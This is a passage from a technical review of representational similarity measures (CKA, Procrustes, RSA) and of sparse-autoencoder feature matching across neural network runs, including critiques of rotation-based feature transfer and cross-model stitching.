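Comparing inputs instead of units gives the same CKA score. For each network, the table K = YᵀY contains the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two networks' tables, with each table treated as one long vector. Rotating a network's activations by an orthogonal matrix Q doesn't change its table, because (QY)ᵀ(QY) = YᵀY, so CKA doesn't change either.

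Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a closely related, older method from neuroscience. For each of two networks, it makes a table of how differently the network responds to each pair of inputs, usually measured as one minus the correlation between the two activation vectors. It then correlates the two tables.

Procrustes similarity is (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖Yᴬ‖ · ‖Yᴮ‖), where s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of Yᴬ(Yᴮ)ᵀ. Rotating either network's activations doesn't change these singular values. The numerator of CKA is s₁² + s₂² + …, so CKA gives the largest singular values much more weight than Procrustes similarity does.

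Neither score can show whether individual units match. In the earlier 45-degree example, both scores are 1, but the best one-to-one pairing has a correlation of only 0.71. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that CKA can't help choose a map between two networks. Every rotated version of a good map has the same CKA, but most would ruin the performance of the network that receives the activations.

### Low scores between networks with the same features

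Liu and colleagues worked out what CKA measures when two networks have the same features but different directions for them, so that Yᴬ = AZ and Yᴮ = BZ. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ZZᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity for a large number of inputs. Then Yᴬ(Yᴮ)ᵀ is close to a multiple of ABᵀ, and CKA approaches

⟨Gᴬ, Gᴮ⟩ / (‖Gᴬ‖ · ‖Gᴮ‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, Gᴬ = AᵀA and Gᴮ = BᵀB. RSA has the same limit.

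In the earlier example with three features and two units, Gᴬ has three entries of 1 and six of −½, so its squared entries add up to 4.5. Gᴮ has three entries of 1 and two of −1, which gives 5. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up gives 3 + ½ + ½ = 4. CKA is therefore

4/√(4.5 × 5) = 4/√22.5 ≈ 0.84

The two networks have identical features, so the whole shortfall from 1 comes from the angles between them.

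With more features per unit, the score can fall much further. If both networks draw the entries of their n feature directions independently from a normal distribution, CKA with m units is about

m/(m + n + 1)

The predicted CKA is roughly m/n when the number of features, n, is much larger than the number of units, m. With ten features per unit, it is 0.09. Simulations by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 features closely matched this prediction. A similar calculation gives a Procrustes similarity of about 0.85√(m/n), or 0.27 with ten features per unit.

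Scores can also be low for reasons other than superposition. With as many units as features, the formula still gives only about 0.5, because random encodings stretch some directions and shrink others. Duplicate units can also lower scores. Suppose network A has ten copies of a unit for feature 1 and one unit for feature 2, while network B has one unit for feature 1 and ten for feature 2. Every unit has an exact copy in the other network, but CKA is only 0.20. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplicated or redundant features can make CKA low even when two networks compute the same function from the same essential features. Near duplicates occur in practice, for instance among GPT-2's universal neurons.

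A few unusual inputs can also dominate the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input's activation vector far enough away can bring CKA close to zero. The changed activations then vary almost entirely along one direction, which accounts for little of the variance in the originals. They also shifted part of the data in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped towards zero, even though the same linear classifier could label both with over 90% accuracy.

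Shifts this large may be rare in image networks, but language models naturally produce outliers, such as the huge activations on the first token of a text. These outliers can raise CKA if both models have them and lower it if only one does.

Unrelated activity also lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a limit for two representations that are identical except for strong noise added to one. If the shared signal has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA can fall to about √(k/P) or less.

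### Pairs with fewer shared features can score higher

Liu and colleagues found that superposition lowers some CKA scores more than others, so the scores can also misrank pairs of networks by how many features they share. In their simulations, each network had 1,000 features, and the two networks in a pair shared between 70% and 100% of them. Some pairs with partial overlap scored higher than pairs with full overlap because their features were less compressed.

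The calculation for random encodings can be extended to this case. If each network has l features, a share u of which both have, CKA is about

u · √(mᴬmᴮ / ((mᴬ + l + 1)(mᴮ + l + 1)))

where mᴬ and mᴮ are the numbers of units. A network with 450 units would score 0.20 against a network with 150 units that has all the same 1,000 features. It would score 0.22 against a network with 450 units that shares only 700 of them.

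This makes trends across model sizes hard to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks approached 1 as the networks got wider. Wider networks may share more features, or they may just pack their features less tightly, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Brown and colleagues saw no such rise in the correlation between matched neurons, so two networks' geometry can apparently converge even when their neurons don't.

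### Recovering the features before comparing

If superposition lowers the scores, recovering the features should raise them. Liu and colleagues first tested this on artificial networks that compressed 1,024 known features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. The more the networks compressed the features, the worse one network's activations predicted another's. But when a decoder trained on the true features recovered them from one network, the recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly, as long as there were enough units for recovery to work. SAEs trained only on the activations restored most of the lost alignment.

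They then compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models, on 50,000 ImageNet images. For most pairs of layers, SAE latents from one model predicted the other's activations better than the raw activations did. (Their abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments they describe on pretrained models use only vision models.)

The result on pretrained models fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Liu and colleagues trained the SAEs for each pair of models jointly, partly to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's latents. They then tested the SAEs on the same task with different images. There were also twice as many latents as units, and the latents came from a nonlinear encoder. This added flexibility could improve prediction even if the latents weren't features that both models had learned. The experiment measured the correlation between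 predicted and actual activations, so it doesn't show how much superposition lowers CKA in real networks.

### High scores between networks with different features

A CKA of exactly 1 on many varied inputs would be strong evidence that two networks are similar, because one network's activations would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Every direction in one would then have a counterpart in the other that tracked the same property. But as in the 45-degree example, the score wouldn't show which directions are the features.

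Real scores are below 1, and even a score very close to 1 can hide large differences. Suppose two networks share one strong signal, which carries half the variance in each. In each network, 100 weaker signals carry the other half in equal parts, with none of them shared between the networks. The strong signal has 100 times the variance of a weak one, so it counts 10,000 times as much in CKA, which squares variances. The two networks therefore have a CKA of 0.99, although they share only one of their 101 features. Their Procrustes similarity is 0.50, because that measure doesn't square the variances. Yamins and Nayebi show that a high CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity, but in this example a CKA of 0.99 isn't high enough to guarantee one.

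| Constructed pair of networks | Features in common | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | All | 1 | 1 |
| Three features in two units | All | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Different feature duplicated ten times in each | All | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Random directions, ten features per unit | All | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| One strong shared signal, 100 weak unrelated ones | 1 of 101 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A single direction can dominate real comparisons in the same way. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing the leading principal component, the direction with the most variance, reduced linear CKA between the original and changed activations from 1.0 to 0.27. Procrustes scores changed similarly.

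High scores may also reflect the inputs more than what the networks learned. Davari and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, networks trained with random labels, and untrained networks. Their early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, although the filters looked completely different and weren't equally useful for classification. This is probably because the early layers of almost any network preserve much of the geometry of the images.

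Using too few inputs raises the scores further. If two unrelated networks each have d independent units of equal variance, their CKA on N inputs is about d/(d + N + 1). This is 0.05 for 512 units and 10,000 inputs, but 0.89 for 8,000 units and 1,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased CKA that corrects for this. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA scores between image models were stable with about 10,000 images.

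### Tests of the scores themselves

One early argument for CKA was that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds. Scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated directions in two networks, often failed to match them. But the test assumes that corresponding layers are similar, so passing it can't show that separate runs learn the same features.

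Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether the scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, until each score showed a bigger change than it did between two networks trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. Before any deletion, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

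*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models and measured how well each score distinguished pairs of models that share an architecture and type of training from other pairs. The measure, d′, is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a group.

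| Score | Components deleted before the score registered it | Classifier accuracy at that point | Separation of model families (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 3.91 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 2.96 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 1.55 |

The two tests rank the three scores in opposite orders. CKA did not detect the loss of most of the information the classifier needed, but it was nearly the best at separating model families. RSA was slightly ahead at 3.95, and soft matching of units reached 3.59. Neither test measures how well a score detects shared features. A score that detected only features common to all vision models would do badly on the test by Wu and colleagues because it would not separate the families.

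Ding and colleagues also checked whether larger differences in the scores went with larger differences in accuracy. Across all the language tests, the three scores did about equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.58. For BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, none of the scores predicted well how much accuracy would differ on unusual test questions, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.24. *ReSi* (2024) extended this kind of testing with groups of networks deliberately made similar or different.

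CKA can also change while a network's performance stays almost the same. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear layer into a trained network and trained that layer to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it, while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. Davari and colleagues started with a network that had 85.9% accuracy and retrained it in two ways, one giving all its layers high CKA with each other and the other giving them low CKA. Accuracy was 85.5% and 85.4%, respectively. They also made the grid of scores between layers look like a Christmas tree. They say they don't mean to reject CKA, since ordinary training may not produce such changes.

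### Whether larger models converge

A current dispute shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of score and baseline. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even across images and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) rechecked the evidence with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Like the original work, it used the highest score over all pairs of layers.

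This comparison is biased toward larger models because they have more units, which raises CKA by chance, and more layers, which gives more chances to find a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs, so that the images no longer matched the captions, and recomputed the highest score each time. They then measured how far the real score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

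The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry matches.

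In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the correction itself can remove the trend. The highest score expected by chance depends on the models' effective dimension, so the correction can lower some models' scores more than others'. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed middle or final layers of the language models, the corrected CKA still had a trend in the original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

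Two runs of the same architecture have the same width and depth, so these advantages can't favour one pair of seeds over another. They can still raise every pair's score, which makes the shuffled baseline useful for comparing seeds too.

### The question these scores answer

Liu and colleagues don't consider the scores flawed, and Wu and colleagues argue that different scores capture different kinds of similarity. CKA and Procrustes both measure how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, ignoring rotation and overall scale. This similarity is well defined and has practical consequences. For example, the predictions of ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear readout, depend on the activations only through the table of inner products between inputs. If two networks have the same table, readouts trained on them to detect the same property make the same predictions.

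However, the task often doesn't determine the geometry. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input without nonlinearities. Its last layer can undo any invertible map of the compressed activations, so the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs. Several of their predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

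Two runs can share every feature and still arrange their inputs differently. A low CKA score correctly reflects this difference in geometry, but it doesn't measure how many features the runs share.

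## Carrying features between models with one rotation of activations

Procrustes alignment gives a rotation as well as a similarity score, and researchers can use the rotation to carry a tool from one model to another. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one run also works on a second run after the rotation, that looks like better evidence of shared features than a high similarity score.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) ran this test and concluded that separate runs learn the same features up to a random rotation of the residual stream. The experiments show that one rotation aligns the overall geometry of the streams well, but they provide much weaker evidence that it aligns individual features.

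### Using one run's SAE on another run

McCann used nine public versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed, and ten runs of a toy transformer. Pythia-70m has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The toy transformer has two layers, 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It took strings of three kinds of brackets as input and output the type of each token, the number of unclosed brackets and whether the string was still valid. Five of the toy runs shared the same frozen input and output weights, and the other five learned their own.

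The test works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on one run's activations at some point in the stream.
2. Run the same inputs through a second run and find the rotation that best maps its centred activations onto the first run's.
3. Apply the SAE to the second run's activations, with and without the rotation.

The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean activation, and negative for anything worse. The table shows the ranges across points in the stream. Its toy results come from the runs that shared input and output weights.

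| Measurement | Toy transformer | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance with rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's activity in the two runs, without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| The same correlation, with rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In Pythia, the uncorrected scores were negative from the third block's output onward. Scores recovered just as well in the toy runs that learned their own input and output weights, to between 0.965 and 0.987.

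### What a good reconstruction shows

One of McCann's controls weakens the case for shared features. The toy model's SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These vectors vary as much as real activations in every direction, but they contain no sparse features. Most of the recovery after rotation could therefore come from matching the two runs' covariances.

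A further control would use a rotation that matches only the covariances. It would map the direction of greatest variance in one run onto its counterpart in the other, then do the same for the next direction, and so on, without using the fact that both runs saw the same inputs. If the SAE worked nearly as well with this rotation, we could conclude little about features from the high scores.

Even within a single model, an SAE can also reconstruct activations well but recover few of their features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones.

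The correlations between single latents are better evidence. McCann applied the same SAE to both runs and compared each latent with itself across them, so a search for the best match could not inflate the result. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the point in the stream. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%.

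The remaining disagreement is large, although McCann describes it as a small residual. A correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's activity in one run accounts for about 19% of its variance in the other, and 0.25 means about 6%. The two runs might represent different features, or the same features at different angles to one another, which no rotation can correct. Small alignment errors could also push many latents across the threshold at which they become active.

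A positive correlation can also arise without a shared feature. If the rotation aligns two streams reasonably well, almost any direction will carry similar signals in both, even one that mixes features arbitrarily. Repeating the comparison with random directions that are active equally often would test whether SAE latents correlate more strongly than arbitrary directions do.

### Decoder directions that match too well

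Before applying any rotation, McCann also compared the decoder directions of SAEs trained separately on each run. The closest directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in Pythia's middle layers. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, and that earlier researchers mistook this agreement for shared features.

A rotation can't affect only the encoder, though. Suppose an SAE for run A has encoder matrix E and decoder matrix D, and run B's activations are Q times A's, for an orthogonal matrix Q. The corresponding SAE for B is then

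encoder: EQᵀ  decoder: QD

Both matrices change. If Q is a random rotation, a decoder direction d and its rotated copy Qd are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√512 = 0.04. An SAE with eight latents per dimension has 4,096 directions. Even the closest of that many random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.18 by the earlier formula (the average is nearer 0.16). So the high cosines and the random rotation can't both describe the directions of the same features.

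The SAEs may have shared a starting point, which would explain the cosines, but the paper doesn't say which seeds initialized them. If every SAE started from the same random decoder and training moved the directions only slightly, the decoders would match regardless of what the models had learned. If each direction kept a cosine of c with its starting point and otherwise moved independently, two SAEs would have a cosine of about c². A cosine of 0.92 between them requires a c of only about 0.96, so each direction could have turned by about 16 degrees.

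SAEs can do well on standard tests even when their decoder directions stay close to where they started. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the directions moved little even as reconstruction improved. They then forced every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, and the resulting SAEs still scored close to ordinary ones. Corresponding directions in two such SAEs with the same start would have cosines of about 0.64 or more, well above the 0.5 threshold McCann uses to count a match.

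The amount of data also fits this explanation. McCann trained and tested the SAEs on Pythia activations from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in total, while Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million.

A shared seed has probably misled other researchers. According to Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably explains another group's finding that features match across layers.

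Retraining McCann's SAEs from different seeds would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the raw cosines should fall to about chance, and rotating one decoder by the fitted Q should raise them again wherever the two SAEs found the same features.

### How random the rotation is

McCann also claims that the fitted rotation R is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate in place. On Pythia this distance averages 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions is typically about √(2 × 512) = 32 away.

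These distances are easier to interpret as average matrix entries. For any permutation matrix P, including the identity,

‖R − P‖² = 2d − 2⟨R, P⟩

The inner product ⟨R, P⟩ adds up the d entries of R that P selects, so the average selected entry is

1 − ‖R − P‖²/(2d)

For the identity this is about zero, so a coordinate in one run has no special relation to the coordinate with the same number in the other. For the nearest permutation, McCann reports a distance of 29.6, which gives

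1 − 29.6²/1,024 ≈ 0.14

A perfect one-to-one match would give 1. A random rotation of this size gives at most about 0.13, which is the average given earlier for a unit's best partner, so the nearest permutation does little better than chance.

The small excess over chance may be real, because a random rotation should be at least 29.8 from the nearest permutation and McCann's distances vary by only about 0.03 between cases. Allowing sign flips would raise the chance level to roughly 0.14, but McCann mentions only permutations. A real excess would also fit the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the original coordinates.

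The toy rotations are further from random than the distances suggest. McCann says the distances for the independent toy runs, 10.80 to 11.25, are within 5% of the random value of 11.31. But in 64 dimensions, a distance of 10.80 means an average diagonal entry of 0.09, more than five standard deviations above what a random rotation would give. This may be because every toy run receives the same fixed position encoding, which could keep a few directions in place.

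The other evidence comes from the rotations' eigenvalues, which lie on a circle in the complex plane at angles that show how far each rotation turns each of its planes. McCann compared these angles with those of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was about 1 in each of the 56 cases and for all the angles pooled.

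This test can detect a rotation that leaves much of the stream in place, because many angles would then be near zero, but it can't distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the coordinates. A cycle of L coordinates has L eigenvalues spaced evenly around the circle. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has only about seven cycles, so its eigenvalues are also spread very evenly and it would also get a p-value near 1. *Random permutation matrices under the generalized Ewens measure* (2011) notes that the number of eigenvalues in a given arc behaves similarly for random permutations and random unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of rotations. The distance to the nearest permutation does rule out a plain reordering here.

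The p-values near 1 are also less impressive than they look. The standard test assumes independent points, whose p-values would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of a random rotation are much more evenly spaced than independent points, so they nearly always give a p-value near 1.

A random rotation wouldn't show that the runs share features, because Procrustes alignment returns an orthogonal matrix for any two sets of activations, and that matrix would usually look random for unrelated models too.

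An SAE can fail to transfer between checkpoints even when the rotation between them is not close to random. McCann compared Pythia-70m at step 3,000 with the same run at its last step, 143,000. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, so the coordinates had largely kept their roles. Even so, the SAE had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other checkpoint without correction. Applying the rotation raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the SAE's own checkpoint. This comparison covers one layer of one run.

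### Steering vectors and transplanted facts

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. McCann built each vector by subtracting the average activation on one kind of input from the average on another and added it unchanged to other runs.

In the toy runs with shared input and output weights, a vector that shifted the bracket count worked about equally well in other runs, probably because the shared output weights fixed its direction. Another vector, which suppressed the signal that a string was invalid, needed about four times the dose in other runs. A third, meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets, had no effect in its own run at a low dose but lowered accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

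On Pythia, McCann tested uncorrected vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. The vectors changed predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much in other runs as in the run they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, and *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's forum post about the paper, describes it as steering in the opposite direction. But McCann measured the effect on Pythia with KL divergence, which measures how much predictions change but not in which direction. A random rotation would turn a vector almost perpendicular to its original direction, not opposite to it. The uncorrected vectors probably pushed the other runs into regions that ordinary activations rarely reach.

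The paper's abstract also says that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the paper's steering experiments use only unrotated vectors. The forum post predicts that rotating them would help.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that included the rotation, using language models that each learned a single language. For each pair of languages, they fitted rotations on about 4,000 translated sentences. They then ran the English model on a prompt about one country's capital and took its activations at the country's name. They rotated these activations and inserted them into another model as it processed a prompt about a different country. They counted the transfer as a success if the probability of the first country's capital rose.

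| Inserted activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From the receiving model itself | 76% to 98% |
| From the English model, rotated | 66% to 85% |
| From the English model, not rotated | Clearly below 50% |
| Random, with the English activations' mean and covariance | About 50% |

The ranges cover French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotations on whole sentences, so the rotations worked for a task and a text position not used in the fitting. The result is better evidence of shared content than reconstruction is, because success depends on which country the activations represent.

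It is still weaker than the paper's claim that the rotation changes the prediction to the English model's answer. A capital's probability can rise without becoming the top answer. It might also rise just because the insertion removes the original country, which could be tested by inserting a third country. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. Because they replaced the whole activation vector, the test shows that the information about a country survives the rotation, but not that the two models divide it into the same features.

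### The best rotation for the weights

If two runs were exact rotated copies, the rotation that aligned their activations would also align their weights once their neurons and attention heads were matched. McCann looked for such an alignment between toy runs with shared input and output weights. The search could reorder heads and neurons, rescale neurons, and rotate the residual stream and the coordinates inside each head. The largest mean squared error in any weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, compared with a target of 0.001.

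The aligned runs also used their components differently. McCann replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose. These increases correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between runs, whereas exact copies would correlate at 1. The toy runs therefore differ by more than a rotation, unless the search missed a much better alignment.

McCann also reports that the best rotation for the weights differs from the best one for the activations, and that no compromise improves both. To look for a compromise, McCann minimized

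(1 − λ) × weight error + λ × activation error

for λ = 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Every positive λ gave a worse result on both errors than λ = 0. McCann concludes that the two best rotations lie in disconnected regions.

The formula suggests a problem with the search instead. At λ = 1 only the activation error counts, so a successful search could not end with a higher activation error than the search that ignored activations. At λ = 10 and 100, the weight error has a negative coefficient, so the search gets a better score for making the weights less alike. The best rotation for weights may well differ from the best one for activations, since weights that hardly affect the activations still count towards the weight error, but this experiment doesn't show that the two are disconnected.

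### Affine maps between models of different sizes

McCann argues that the best map between runs is orthogonal and not merely affine. But the paper never fits an affine map, and Procrustes alignment can only return an orthogonal one.

Other comparisons suggest that rotations often capture most of what matters, though they don't always fit best. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites Csiszárik and colleagues' finding that rotations worked as well as general linear maps in the later layers of convolutional networks. Zhou and colleagues compared a rotation with an affine map on held-out sentences. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 81% after the affine map. But the affine map had a lower mean squared error, 0.44 instead of 0.69. They suggest that stretching some directions reduces the error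 but distorts the angles used to find translations.

A rotation can't connect streams with different numbers of dimensions. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses trained affine maps between small and large models of the same family. One map takes the small model's activations to the large model, and another does the reverse. Training penalized errors in both directions and encouraged each map to undo the other.

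To transfer an SAE, they map the large model's activations down, apply the small model's SAE and map the reconstruction back up. Both maps are affine, so this is equivalent to applying a single new SAE to the large model. The down map changes the encoder and the up map changes the decoder. With a rotation, the same matrix would determine both changes.

| Models | Large model's loss | Its loss on mapped activations | SAE's explained variance in the small model | After transfer |
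|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

For the third column, the small model processed the text up to a middle or later layer, and the large model continued from the mapped activations. The large model still predicted text, but less well. The transferred SAEs also lost much of their accuracy, partly because they can detect and write only as many dimensions as the small model's stream has. These scores aren't directly comparable with McCann's, because the models, the layers and the kinds of SAE differ. The transferred SAEs were still a useful starting point for training new ones, and on Pythia they reduced the computation needed to reach high explained variance by 30% to 50%.

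Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in another language, this time with the map applied. In Gemma 2 2B, the model's own German vector produced German answers 81% of the time, and the vector from the 9B model 79% of the time. With the 9B model's vectors, the rate fell from 72% to 6% for Hungarian and from 50% to 0% for Latvian. Vectors for languages common in the training data tended to transfer better.

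Individual latents also transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 latents into structural ones, which stayed active when another model rewrote a sentence with the same structure but different content, and semantic ones, which did not. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. A map fitted to the whole stream reduces its error most by getting common, high-variance directions right, so it can have a low average error and still miss a rare feature such as Latvian. The larger model may also have features that the smaller one lacks, and the average error doesn't show whether the map missed a feature or the smaller model never had it.

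## Matching learned dictionary features instead of neurons

To find out which individual features two models share, researchers can train an SAE on each model and look for partners among the latents:

1. Train one SAE on each model's activations, from separate random starts.
2. Run the same inputs through both models and record how active every latent is on each input.
3. Compute the correlation between every latent in the first SAE and every latent in the second.
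4. Pair the latents one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, or give each latent its best partner.
5. Score the pairs, for instance by their average correlation or by the share above a threshold.

Pairing SAE latents one-to-one is the same assignment problem as in activation matching, because an SAE is a network with one hidden layer and its latents have no fixed order. But if the SAEs recover the same features, their latents will match even when the two models represent those features along different directions, whether rotated or in superposition.

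### How superposition lowers the score for neurons

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how a one-to-one score depends on the way each network mixes its features. As before, let the activations be Az and Bz for the same uncorrelated features z, and scale each of the m units to variance 1. The correlations between the two networks' units are then the entries of ABᵀ, and the score is

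(1/m) · max over P of ⟨P, ABᵀ⟩

The one-to-one matching score reaches 1 only if every unit has a partner that mixes the same features in the same proportions. If each unit in network A carries one feature and each unit in network B mixes k features equally, no pair can have a correlation above 1/√k, which is 0.58 for three features.

Longon and colleagues also proved that the score rises to 1 if a method recovers the features exactly from both networks. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because such a method produces two copies of the same features. How close SAEs come to exact recovery is an open question.

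They tested this with pairs of small networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstructed them. Each feature was present 10% of the time. Unlike the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, these networks had a ReLU on the hidden layer, so the hidden representation could not be rotated freely. The weights show which features each neuron mixes. Separate training runs did arrange the same features differently. Counting only the features that both networks in a pair represented well, almost every neuron's mixture had a correlation below 0.5 with the closest mixture in the other network.

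Longon and colleagues then trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network and compared the latents by soft matching. In networks with 16 or 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons had. With 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the score was close to 1. With 8 neurons the score fell, and the researchers suspect this is because the two networks had few features in common. If so, a low score is correct. At every size, latents correlated better with the true features than neurons did, so the SAEs were recovering features and not just producing sparser activity.

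### Mixed results for image networks

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Longon and colleagues could only check whether the scores rose. They trained SAEs on a middle and a late layer of pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of ViT-B/16 vision transformers, where the networks in each pair differed only in their seed. For the ResNets, replacing neurons with latents raised the soft matching score in the late layer but lowered it in the middle one. For the vision transformers, it raised the score in both layers, and more in the late one.

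The vision transformer results are hard to attribute to superposition because the units were coordinates of the MLP's output, not the neurons inside it. That output goes straight into the residual stream, whose coordinates can rotate, so the original score could be low without any superposition. The ResNet units are the cleaner test because they are ordinary channels followed by a ReLU, but their results were mixed. Longon and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layer were already well separated, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits. Testing this would require a separate measure of superposition.

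They also used ridge regression to predict one network's neurons from the other network, and latents were generally better predictors than neurons. Latents from pretrained networks also predicted human brain scans better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. Some of the gain could come from the SAE's extra width and nonlinear encoder, as in the similar tests by Liu and colleagues.

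Predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, this should have been the easiest prediction, since each latent could be predicted from its counterpart alone. Longon and colleagues blame the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs. The SAEs may also have found partly different features.

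### Comparing language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs across language models of different sizes and generations. They hypothesized that latents that respond to the same words have similar positions relative to one another in each model's activation space, but they didn't claim that the latents are the same.

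For each latent in one model, they found the most correlated latent in the other, typically using 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text. Both models had to divide text into the same tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword, and pairs in which several latents shared the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

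They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining latents, using RSA and SVCCA, a form of CCA that first drops directions with little variance. The paired latents take the place of the inputs, so a high score means the two sets of directions have a similar arrangement. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but random pairs scored only 0.0004.

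Groups of latents about one topic often matched well too. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 21 latents about countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Beating random pairing shows that latents active on the same tokens tend to have related directions, but not that they represent the same features. The scores also depend heavily on the filters, which remove the worst pairs. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The scores describe only the most similar fifth of the latents.

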